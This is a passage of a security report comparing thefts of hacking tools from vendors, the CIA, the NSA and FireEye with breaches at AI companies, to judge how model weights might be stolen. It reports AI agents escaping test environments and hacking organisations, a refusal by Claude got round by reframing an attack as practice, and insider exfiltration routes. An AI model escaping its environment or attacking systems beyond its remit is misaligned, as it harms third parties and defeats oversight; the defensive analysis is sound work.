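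Kaspersky therefore collected Coruna's components from links that still worked and compared the code itself. It concluded that one exploit was an updated version of a Triangulation exploit, and that four others used the same underlying framework. Two of those four dated from after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. The developers had also added support for Apple processors released in late 2023. Kaspersky was confident that the same author had written this part of both tools, and judged that one team had maintained Coruna rather than assembling it from other people's exploits.

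Kaspersky did not name Coruna's author, but its finding makes the former employees' account more informative. If Coruna had been a patchwork, Trenchant could have built one piece and had nothing to do with the rest. A continuously maintained kit is more likely to have come from one developer or a small group working together. If Trenchant was that developer or part of that group, whoever attacked Kaspersky's staff in 2023 probably had access to its work.

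Trenchant probably built at least part of Coruna. This conclusion relies heavily on the accounts of two anonymous people, but the technical evidence is consistent with what they said, and nobody has offered a better-supported alternative.

### Did Williams supply it?

Even if Trenchant built the kit, someone other than Williams could have leaked it. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, a commentary on the TechCrunch report, distinguishes who built the kit from how it got out, which it says remains unclear.

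There are good reasons to suspect Williams. He had access to all of Trenchant's products and was selling them to a Russian broker during the years in question. The December 2023 contract matched a price offer for phone exploits, and Coruna's code covers no iOS version released after that month. A suspected Russian espionage group later used the kit. One of the Chinese criminals' copies was a debug version, which is meant for developers, and its internal code names were still readable. Someone who received files from inside the company or from a customer would be more likely to have that version than someone who captured the exploits during an attack.

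None of these points is conclusive. Prosecutors have never said what the eight tools attacked, so we don't know that any of them worked on an iPhone. The dates may also match by coincidence, since Apple's January 2024 update would have made Coruna useless against current phones no matter who had leaked it.

The numbers don't obviously match either. Williams admitted to stealing eight "components", while Coruna contains 23 exploits. But Trenchant sold both single components and larger tools made of several, so one of his eight items could have contained many exploits. The comparison neither rules him out nor helps much to identify him.

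The order of users in Google's account raises another difficulty, because the first known user was a surveillance vendor's customer, not a Russian group. That vendor might have bought the kit from Operation Zero or another broker. It might also have been Trenchant itself, serving a legitimate customer, in which case the Russian group could have obtained the exploits some other way. Google also saw only the attacks it detected, so the Russians may have had Coruna long before the summer of 2025.

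Williams's theft is a plausible source of Coruna, and no other known leak from Trenchant fits as well. But we know about his theft partly because the FBI caught him, and there might be a second thief or a careless customer who hasn't been identified. Sealed statements from Trenchant and the American intelligence agencies describe the tools he sold and the harm they caused. Unless a court releases those statements or someone who has read them speaks, there isn't enough public evidence to determine whether Coruna was among the tools he sold.

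## The CIA, the NSA and FireEye: losses at better-defended organisations

Two American intelligence agencies and a leading security company also lost hacking tools, although they had far more money or expertise for defence than most of the surveillance vendors that lost theirs. Those vendors were mostly fairly small companies, and Hacking Team in particular looked after its network badly. The agencies' and security company's losses help test whether carelessness alone explains the vendors' breaches. One of the CIA's own developers stole a large part of its hacking tools in 2016. Exploits from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, began appearing online the same year. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service took attack tools from FireEye, a company that others hired to deal with break-ins.

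### The CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing material about the CIA's hacking tools under the name "Vault 7". Fortune (2024) reported that the files revealed how the agency hacked Apple and Android phones abroad and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

A CIA task force finished its investigative report that October. Senator Ron Wyden later obtained a redacted excerpt, which had been used as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

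The tools were on DevLAN, a software development network belonging to the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) describes everyday security there as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and no effective control stopped them from copying files to portable drives. The Center had not restricted most of its sensitive tools to the people working on them. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

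The network also had no monitoring of user activity, and its servers kept poor audit records. As a result, the task force could only say that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

DevLAN had nevertheless passed its security certification and met every CIA requirement of the time. The agency had stronger safeguards on its main office network, but let the owners of "mission systems" such as DevLAN largely police themselves so that they could work faster. Hacking Team's managers gave investigators much the same explanation for their company's weak internal security.

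The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement. The task force wrote that if the thief had instead given the files to a hostile state that kept them secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought a theft of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems could go unnoticed in the same way. Dawn reported that a CIA spokesman declined to discuss the report but said the agency tries to use the best available technology against changing threats.

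### How Joshua Schulte kept his access

The thief was Joshua Schulte, who worked at the Center as a developer from 2012 to 2016 and administered one of its servers for part of that time. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the events as prosecutors presented them at trial. In March 2016 the CIA moved him to another branch after disputes with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered the immediate transfer of the developers' administrator rights to another division.

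This was a better response than that of NSO, which left Isakov's access unchanged after telling him about his dismissal hearing. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost his rights, and the session kept working. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the archives of the Center's tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Revoking an employee's rights doesn't help much if a session he opened earlier stays open.

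Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer. By 5 May he had wiped its drives.

Some warning signs at the CIA were more specific than the low morale that many i-Soon employees shared. For example, a developer restored access that the agency had just revoked, which few developers do. The task force found that the agency had failed to coordinate its response to signs that someone with access posed a risk, partly because its medical, personnel and security offices and line managers did not always share what they knew.

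In March 2020 Schulte's first jury convicted him of contempt of court and making false statements but could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 of stealing the files and passing them on, and a third convicted him in 2023 of offences involving child sexual abuse images. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, most of it for the leak. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Furman said that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage", Fortune reported.

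### The folder that probably stayed behind

Even the size of the theft is uncertain. Prosecutors said that Schulte took the Center's entire "tool development archives". The CIA task force agreed that WikiLeaks had everything in two parts of DevLAN, a source code store and a platform where staff shared documents. But it judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code.

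The task force gave three reasons. The CIA had protected the Gold folder better than the rest, and at several terabytes, it was harder to copy out. WikiLeaks had also published older code even though the Gold folder contained newer versions that were easier to use.

These reasons are sensible but indirect. WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of what it held, and the task force admitted to making "educated assumptions" because the network's records were poor. The prosecutors spoke later and had more evidence, though their phrase does not necessarily include the Gold folder. If the task force was right, one thief with administrator rights took much of the network's data but not the most valuable part, which was better guarded.

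### What is known about the Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered NSA hacking tools for sale online. It also published some of them, including exploits for Cisco and Fortinet network equipment, and released more over the following months.

Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) cites four people with direct knowledge of the investigation into how the first tools escaped. They said it was focusing on a mistake made about three years earlier, when an NSA employee or contractor left the tools on a remote computer during an operation and Russian hackers found them. Investigators had by then discounted both a leaker like Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed NSA documents in 2013, and a break-in at the agency's headquarters. If the investigators were right, the tools escaped because the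 NSA used them, and security at headquarters cannot remove that risk.

The person responsible admitted the mistake soon afterwards, so the NSA knew for years that outsiders might have the tools. Rather than warn the makers of the affected products, it adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, which would also have let it watch rival spies at work. The sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using the tools against American or allied targets, so the agency felt no duty to warn the makers immediately. But a thief could have stored the tools or used them where the NSA wasn't looking.

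Reuters' sources described an unconfirmed theory. Investigators had not ruled out that the person left the tools exposed on purpose, or that several people had made similar mistakes. The sources also spoke before the group released its most damaging exploits, which may have come from somewhere else.

In July 2019, SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up* reported that the United States had still not announced whether it suspected insiders, Russian intelligence or someone else. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said that "anything could be true".

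### Harold Martin

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, FBI agents raided the Maryland home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. They found about 50 terabytes of information from 1996 to 2016 in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, Martin admitted that he had been taking classified material since the late 1990s. In July 2019 he was sentenced to nine years in prison for keeping it.

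The timing made Martin an obvious suspect for the leak. Hours before the Shadow Brokers advertised the tools, a Twitter account that investigators attributed to him asked someone for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks". Investigators also said he would have had access to the information that appeared online.

But the government never charged him with passing anything on, and the Shadow Brokers kept publishing while he was in custody. Prosecutors told the judge they had found no proof that he shared the documents with anyone, Engadget reported. The judge acknowledged there was no evidence he had intended to share them, according to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019).

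Martin could have been the source of the tools even if he did not leak them. The security expert Schneier (2017) suggested in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that someone might have hacked Martin and taken the tools from his collection. Schneier thought the dates made this possible, but no public evidence confirms it.

Even if Martin had nothing to do with the Shadow Brokers, he carried secret files home for nearly two decades while working for at least seven contractors, and nobody stopped him. His home was also much less secure than the agencies he took the files from. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* describes another case, in which NSA employee Nghia Hoang Pho removed large amounts of classified information and received a 66-month prison sentence.

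### The NSA's unfinished repairs

The NSA had already had a public warning about insiders in Snowden's disclosures of June 2013, after which it began 40 security projects. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven that dealt with privileged access and found that the NSA had properly completed two and partly completed two more.

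The other three had largely failed. The agency still did not fully monitor its privileged users, and it had not reduced their number or the number of people authorised to move data on removable media. At the start it had not known how many privileged users it had, because it counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet that it later could not produce. It removed some users' rights, made them reapply and reported the result as a reduction, but the number of privileged users kept rising afterwards.

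The Department of Defense Inspector General also reported unlocked server racks at three of the four sites its auditors visited, including the NSA's large data centre in Utah.

The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that no measure could remove all insider risk. The auditors accepted both points but still thought it could have done more. Defense One (2019) reported that, three years later, the NSA's own inspector general was still finding removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses and data centres without proper two-person access controls. These findings don't establish how the Shadow Brokers got their tools, but they show that an agency with enormous resources had left routine security work unfinished even after a recent, humiliating theft.

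### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The Shadow Brokers' most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let malicious software spread between machines without anyone opening a link or a file. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. In June NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, also used EternalBlue.

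According to SecurityWeek, American officials believe North Korea and Russia used the stolen NSA tools in such attacks. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) attributes NotPetya to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A New York Times passage quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) puts the cost of the attacks that used the NSA's tools at more than $10 billion. That cost fell on hospitals, businesses and government bodies that had no part in making or losing EternalBlue. Criminals had also reused Hacking Team's exploits within days of the leak, but EternalBlue was far more destructive because it could spread by itself.

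### FireEye: the second phone

FireEye investigated break-ins at other organisations and tested their defences. Its "red teams", security staff who imitate real attackers with a client's permission, carried out the tests with a collection of attack tools that FireEye had built up.

In late November 2020, a FireEye system raised an alert because an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this one would have been easy to ignore. Somebody asked the employee, who had not registered the second phone. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that this first revealed the intruder. More than 100 employees then investigated almost around the clock for weeks.

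The intruders had been inside FireEye's network for months. Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain* dates the earliest compromise to spring 2020. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that Mandia told senators the intruders worked for a few hours one day and might not return for a week. They had little need to hurry because they had also broken into at least 60 other organisations.

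FireEye announced the theft on 8 December, about two weeks after the alert. The stolen tools contained no zero-days, many were already public, and FireEye (2020) did not expect them to improve the attacker's abilities much. It did not know whether the attacker would use or publish the tools, so it released hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognise them. It also listed the known flaws that others should patch. By late February 2021 it had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools.

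The CIA's Center had done much less to prepare for a loss. According to its task force, it had concentrated on building cyber weapons and neglected to prepare "mitigation packages" in case they got out. Publishing countermeasures was also easier for FireEye than it would be for an intelligence agency or an exploit vendor, because FireEye's tools used known methods and it could describe them without destroying their value. An exploit vendor that helps the public block its stolen zero-day also disables the product it sells.

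After exhausting nearly every other lead on how the intruders had got in, FireEye's staff took apart Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds, and found hidden code in its official updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and warned the public the next day. FireEye was breached through a supplier's update, whereas Hacking Team had suffered for leaving an old appliance unpatched.

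In April 2021 the White House (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the attacker, and said American intelligence agencies had high confidence in that attribution. The Treasury Department said the SVR had taken the red-team tools. Russia denied involvement. The SVR's hackers are also known as APT29, the group that Google later linked to the attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites.

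Of the losses described so far, this is the clearest case of a state breaking into a company that held offensive tools. It was probably an OC4 operation or higher on RAND's scale. But the tools may not have been the main target. Mandia said the intruders went after particular people and information, as if working from a list of intelligence requirements.

FireEye also found an operation that the American government had missed. According to The Washington Times (2021), the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and federal cybersecurity officials did not know until a private company told them. Charles Carmakal of FireEye said the campaign might have gone on for "much, much longer" if the intruders had left his company alone, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

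### How long each loss went unnoticed

| Case | Theft or first entry | Discovery | Interval | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, Schulte | 20 April 2016 | 7 March 2017 | 321 days | WikiLeaks' announcement |
| NSA, Shadow Brokers | Unknown, perhaps about 2013 | Soon after the mistake, if Reuters' sources are right; otherwise perhaps August 2016 | Unknown | An employee's admission, or publication |
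| NSA and other agencies, Martin | From the late 1990s | August 2016 | Nearly two decades | An FBI investigation |
| FireEye | Spring 2020 | Late November 2020 | Roughly five to eight months | An alert about a second phone |

The intervals don't all start from the same event. FireEye's starts with the intruders' first entry, because the date they took the tools is not public, while the CIA's starts with the theft. Even so, the agencies discovered their losses no faster than the vendors did. Hacking Team and NSO learned of theirs within weeks, and only Trenchant took longer than the CIA.

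NSO, Trenchant, Cellebrite, Hacking Team and the CIA all learned of their thefts from outsiders or from the thief. Of the victims, only FireEye is known to have detected the theft through its own monitoring. But detecting intruders was FireEye's business, and few companies could have assigned 100 experienced investigators to the case.

### Commercial ownership, the asset or the organisation of the work

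Commercial ownership does not explain these losses well. The CIA had no shareholders, yet its developers shared administrator passwords on a network without activity monitoring. Trenchant, a commercial company, kept its code on an air-gapped network. FireEye, also a commercial company, handled its theft better than the CIA or the NSA handled theirs.

The kind of asset explains more, especially why people steal these files. The CIA task force called the threat to zero-day exploits and offensive tools "exceptional", and recommended separate infrastructure and strict need-to-know access for them. But the Gold folder is evidence that such files can be protected. It held a more valuable form of the same kind of asset, on the same network as the stolen archives, and it probably wasn't stolen. Its size may have helped prevent the theft as much as its protection did.

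The best explanation is how organisations arrange this work. People who build attack tools need to share code, test it and change it quickly, so their employers give them broad access and exempt them from controls that apply to other staff. The CIA let the Center run its own network, and NSO and Hacking Team also left their source code easier to reach than it needed to be. None of these arrangements depended on the organisation's size or ownership.

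This explanation fits FireEye badly. No published account suggests that its red team was careless, and the intruders used a supplier's update that thousands of other organisations also received. A well-run organisation may still fail to keep out a capable state, but it can notice the intrusion sooner.

The NSA case is also inconclusive. The 2016 audit describes the kind of weakness that might have allowed a theft, but if an operative left the tools on a remote computer, better control of privileged users at headquarters would not have prevented the loss.

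Three cases are too few to show how often each kind of organisation loses its tools. Intelligence agencies hold far more offensive tools than any vendor, so they may lose a smaller share of them. To work that out, we would need to count the organisations that kept their tools safe, as well as the thefts that nobody noticed or announced. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers published what they had, and FireEye chose to disclose its loss, but a state that steals exploits usually has good reason to keep quiet. FireEye's tools also contained no zero-days, so we can infer little from its case about how much effort a state would put into stealing something more valuable.

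## Incidents at AI companies

AI developers have also had break-ins, leaks and employees who copied files. No incident made public so far resembles the Trenchant case, in which one thief repeatedly took the company's best products. In the known incidents at leading AI companies, insiders and intruders mostly obtained research secrets or access to internal systems.

These incidents do different kinds of damage, though news reports tend to call them all hacks. Stolen weights give the thief a working model, while stolen research secrets, such as training methods, only help a competitor build its own. Access to internal systems can lead to either kind of theft, depending on how far the intruder gets, but many attempts fail before anything is stolen.

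### Weights that leaked

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and gave the weights, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Many approved researchers already had copies, so the leaker did not need to break into Meta.

Meta asked websites to take copies down, which had little effect once thousands of people had them. Programmers soon got the smaller LLaMA models running on ordinary laptops, and researchers at Stanford turned the smallest one into a chatbot for less than $600. The commercial damage to Meta was probably small, since it let the public download the next version that July. But Meta had wanted to control who could use the first version, and it lost that control within days.

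The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. A watermark may help a company recognise its model, but it doesn't stop anyone from running it.

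In both leaks, the weights got out after the developer had shared them, so neither is much evidence of how well Meta or Mistral guarded the copies on their own machines. An earlier theft from NovelAI, a small start-up that sells story-writing and image-generating models, is more like the thefts from surveillance vendors. In October 2022 an intruder got into NovelAI's code repositories, and its proprietary image models were soon circulating online. NovelAI had made them by further training a model that anyone could already download, so the thief gained much less than a frontier model.

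As of early December 2026, no developer of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, has confirmed a theft of unreleased weights. The distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September copied models' behaviour but not their weights. A theft may still have gone unannounced or unnoticed, as the first thefts at Trenchant did for 30 months. Frontier weights are so large that copying them is easier to notice, but only if the company checks for large transfers.

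### The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The public found out in July 2024, when anonymous sources told The New York Times. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). The hacker is not known to have taken any model weights.

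OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI thought telling them was unnecessary because the hacker had taken no user or partner data. The company also believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. It has not published the evidence for that belief, and a hacker working for a state would have tried to look like a private individual.

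The intrusion started an argument inside OpenAI about its security, according to Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 and denied that his warning was the reason.

OpenAI kept the theft quiet because the stolen material was its own and included no one else's data. The newspaper report came about 15 months after the staff meeting. Other AI companies may also have kept similar losses quiet, so a count of public incidents is probably too low.

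### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where Google trains its models. Prosecutors said that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor could use the documents to build better training systems, but they did not contain a trained model.

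Ding got the material past Google's monitoring by copying text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading these to a personal Google Cloud account. A system that scans for known confidential files may not recognise the same text in a new document. Isakov had to disable a protection before he could copy NSO's code, whereas Ding used ordinary software already on his computer.

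Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer in 2022, and by the following year he had founded his own AI company in China. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, which made him appear to be at work there while he was in China.

Google noticed that month that he had uploaded further files, and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google accepted this at the time. After he resigned in late December, it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Google first looked closely at its existing records of his network activity after learning this, and found the earlier uploads about 19 months after the first of them.

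At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years in prison each, and seven of stealing trade secrets, which carry up to ten. The defence's argument is still relevant to security, because a company that shares documents so widely has thousands of people to monitor.

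### Lawsuits over departing staff

Prosecutors had to prove the criminal case against Ding beyond reasonable doubt. Most disputes about AI staff who leave with secrets, however, are civil suits between competitors, and the public knows them mainly through one side's allegations.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model and had accepted a job at OpenAI. In its complaint, xAI accused him of copying confidential files to a personal device, after renaming some of them, and of deleting records of what he had done. According to xAI, he did this around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI shares.

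A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to obtain its secrets. xAI accused another engineer of wirelessly sending source code from his work computer to his own devices. OpenAI said that it had no interest in other companies' secrets and called the suit part of Musk's harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that the complaint described the conduct of former employees but included too little about OpenAI's own conduct. That conclusion did not require her to decide whether the employees took the files.

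Apple made a comparable accusation in July 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI conspired with former Apple employees to take a shortcut to its own line of AI-powered devices. One of them, Chang Liu, had worked for eight years on some of Apple's most sensitive products. Apple says that a rare bug let him access confidential material on its servers for weeks after his employment ended, and that it found the bug while examining his messages with a colleague who still worked there.

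Apple's secrets concerned devices, so the suit adds nothing to what is known about the theft of models. But the alleged bug resembles the open session that let Schulte keep his access at the CIA. If Apple's account is right, an AI developer benefited.

These suits are weak evidence of how common theft is. Leading AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, and a lawsuit can discourage people from leaving. An employer may also settle quietly with someone who did take files, without filing a public complaint.

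### From OpenAI's help forum to its source code

In July 2026, three researchers in India broke into OpenAI's systems, which gave the public its most detailed view of a leading AI company's defences. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the small security firm Hacktron got from OpenAI's public help forum to its private source code in less than 72 hours. They reported the flaws at once and published their account in September. Headlines such as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* focused on their use of Claude.

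The researchers' own timeline, which rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names, supplies the times on 25 July:

| When (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin to study how the forum handles uploaded images. |
| 24 July, evening | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5. |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum. |
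| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI. |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's code, then stop. |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its part of the problem. |

Two separate weaknesses made this possible. The forum runs on Discourse, discussion software that another company hosts for OpenAI. Discourse used an image decoder called libheif, which had a flaw that could let an attacker take over the server by uploading a picture. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that libheif's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier. But they had not labelled the change as a security fix, and Discourse was still using a version without it. (Deutscher puts the break-in in June, a month earlier than the researchers do.)

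The second weakness was in OpenAI's own login system. People could sign in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a configuration error let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of anyone who had done so, without the account holder clicking on anything. Some of the account holders worked for OpenAI, and one had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub.

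### What the researchers reached

The code was in OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that holds many projects. To prove they had access, the researchers had the employee's Codex submit a harmless edit to a documentation file for review. OpenAI did not accept the edit. The researchers say they chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told The Wall Street Journal that the monorepo contains the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They thought it probably did not contain weights, according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report on the Journal's article. So the researchers gained access to internal systems from which a thief could have stolen research secrets, but they are not known to have reached any weights.

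The researchers could probably have reached more than they did. Employees can connect ChatGPT and Codex to email and the messaging service Slack as well as to GitHub, and the researchers described the access they could theoretically have gained as "huge", though they did not test it. We therefore don't know whether a hostile intruder could have moved from the code or the messages to the weights, or how soon OpenAI would have noticed someone copying the repository.

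One account could open so much partly because, as Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, GitHub permissions apply to a whole repository. A company can require a second person to approve changes to one part of a monorepo, but it can't use the same settings to hide that part from someone who may read the rest. Required review could therefore have kept an intruder from altering OpenAI's code, but not from reading it. Coding agents make this worse because they can search a large body of code much faster than a person can.

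### How OpenAI replied

OpenAI repaired its login system about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September. After reviewing its GitHub records, it said it had found "limited reading" of private repositories' metadata and code changes, according to 凤凰网's Chinese version of the statement. This doesn't necessarily contradict the researchers, since nobody can propose an edit without seeing some information about the repository. But "limited" is OpenAI's own description, and the company has not published the records.

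The break-in was only partly within OpenAI's bug-hunting programme, although Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, calls it part of one. Such programmes pay outsiders to report flaws and promise not to take legal action against them for looking. OpenAI told the researchers that it was paying for the flaw on its own side and that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. It may have excluded the forum because another company hosted it. An attacker would have ignored that exclusion, and the forum turned out to be connected to employees' accounts.

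The size of the payment also drew criticism. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) quotes the commentator Theo Jaffee, who suggested that access to the monorepo might have sold for 1,000 times what OpenAI paid, or $6.5 million. That is a little less than Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit. The figure is a guess, because nobody publishes prices for access to an AI company's code, and this access would have lasted only until OpenAI found the error. Still, a thief could probably have sold the access for far more than OpenAI paid, so OpenAI was depending on the honesty of whoever found the flaw.

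In the week of the news reports, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had carried out a serious security audit since the summer and had found and fixed some serious problems, which he did not list.

### How much Claude contributed

The researchers first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to approved security professionals. It helped them find the missing fix but could not produce an exploit that worked reliably against the forum's real configuration. Opus 5 came out while they were still trying, and Trent says it produced a first working version in about three hours. Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote system. The researchers then had it attack their own copy of the forum as a practice exercise, and it succeeded in another four hours, Plumb reports.

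Trent argues that Claude got too much credit in the headlines. The three researchers chose the target, noticed the weak point in the image uploads and found the error in OpenAI's login system. Without that error, they would have had access only to a help forum. This is a fair description of who did what, but Claude did the slow part, which used to take a specialist much longer. Fisher needed two weeks in 2015 to find a way into Hacking Team's appliance. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but a three-day attack gives a defender far less time to notice anything.

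The work was also cheap. The team spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*. Trent gives the same figure for a wider project in which the researchers also found the image flaw at several other companies, so the attack on OpenAI alone may have cost less. The money and time spent fit OC2 on RAND's scale, the same class as Fisher, although three people took part and had been studying AI companies for some months beforehand.

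Few of the targets seem to have been monitoring for attacks. Trent reports that during the wider project the researchers sent companies thousands of malformed images, some of which crashed the machines processing them, and that only Shopify noticed. No published account suggests that OpenAI detected the break-in before the researchers reported it.

### Attempts

Companies rarely announce attacks that fail, so little is public about them. OpenAI described one in October 2024. A group that OpenAI suspected of operating from China had posed as ChatGPT users in need of help and emailed employees an attachment that would have installed spyware. OpenAI said that its security systems kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, and that it began investigating after a tip from outside the company.

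Any large technology company routinely receives emails of this kind, and OpenAI did not say what the group was after. The group could have used access to an employee's computer to look for research secrets or customers' data as well as weights.

AI agents also broke out of test environments in 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

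## What the cases share and how far they carry over to weights

No developer of a leading model has confirmed a theft of its unreleased weights, so anyone studying how one might happen has to reason from other kinds of theft. Thefts of hacking tools and related company files are the closest equivalent with a long public record.

### Eleven losses side by side

| Case | Route | Attacker | Time to discovery | Who noticed | Where the asset went |
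|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma Group, 2014 | Break-in, details unclear | Outsider (Fisher) | Unknown | The thief announced it | Published |
| Hacking Team, 2015 | Old VPN appliance, then a bridge between networks | Outsider (Fisher) | 44 days from entry | The thief announced it | Published; criminals and spies reused it |
| Cellebrite, 2016 | Web server holding an old backup | Unidentified hacker | Unknown, perhaps weeks or longer | Journalists | Partly published |
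| CIA, 2016 | Administrator session that outlived his rights | Employee (Schulte) | 321 days | WikiLeaks announced it | Partly published |
| NSA, Shadow Brokers, 2016 | Disputed; perhaps tools left on a remote computer | Unknown | Unknown | An employee who owned up, or the publishers | Published; used in WannaCry and NotPetya |
| NSA and other agencies, to 2016 | Files carried home | Contractor (Harold Martin) | Nearly two decades | FBI | His house, car and shed |
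| NSO Group, 2018 | Portable drive, after disabling a block | Employee (Isakov) | At least 29 days | The intended buyer | Recovered |
| FireEye, 2020 | Hidden code in a supplier's update | Russian foreign intelligence | Five to eight months from entry | FireEye | The Russian service; no known use |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025 | Portable drive, from an air-gapped network | General manager (Williams) | 30 months | FBI | A Russian broker and at least one customer |
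| i-Soon, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown, probably an employee | Unknown | The leaker published it | Published |
| Magnet Forensics, 2026 (alleged) | Copied files or memory | Former contractor | About 19 months after he left | Magnet, after publication | Published, then taken down |

FireEye is the only victim whose own monitoring certainly revealed the theft. How soon the other thefts were discovered depended heavily on what the thief did next. Fisher wanted publicity and Isakov wanted a quick sale, and both thefts came to light within weeks. Williams sold discreetly to one broker and went unnoticed for 30 months. No one has proved that Harold Martin gave his files to anyone, and he kept taking them for nearly twenty years.

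The employees who stole from NSO, Trenchant and the CIA could all access far more than their work seems to have required. The thefts from Hacking Team, Cellebrite and the CIA also involved backups.

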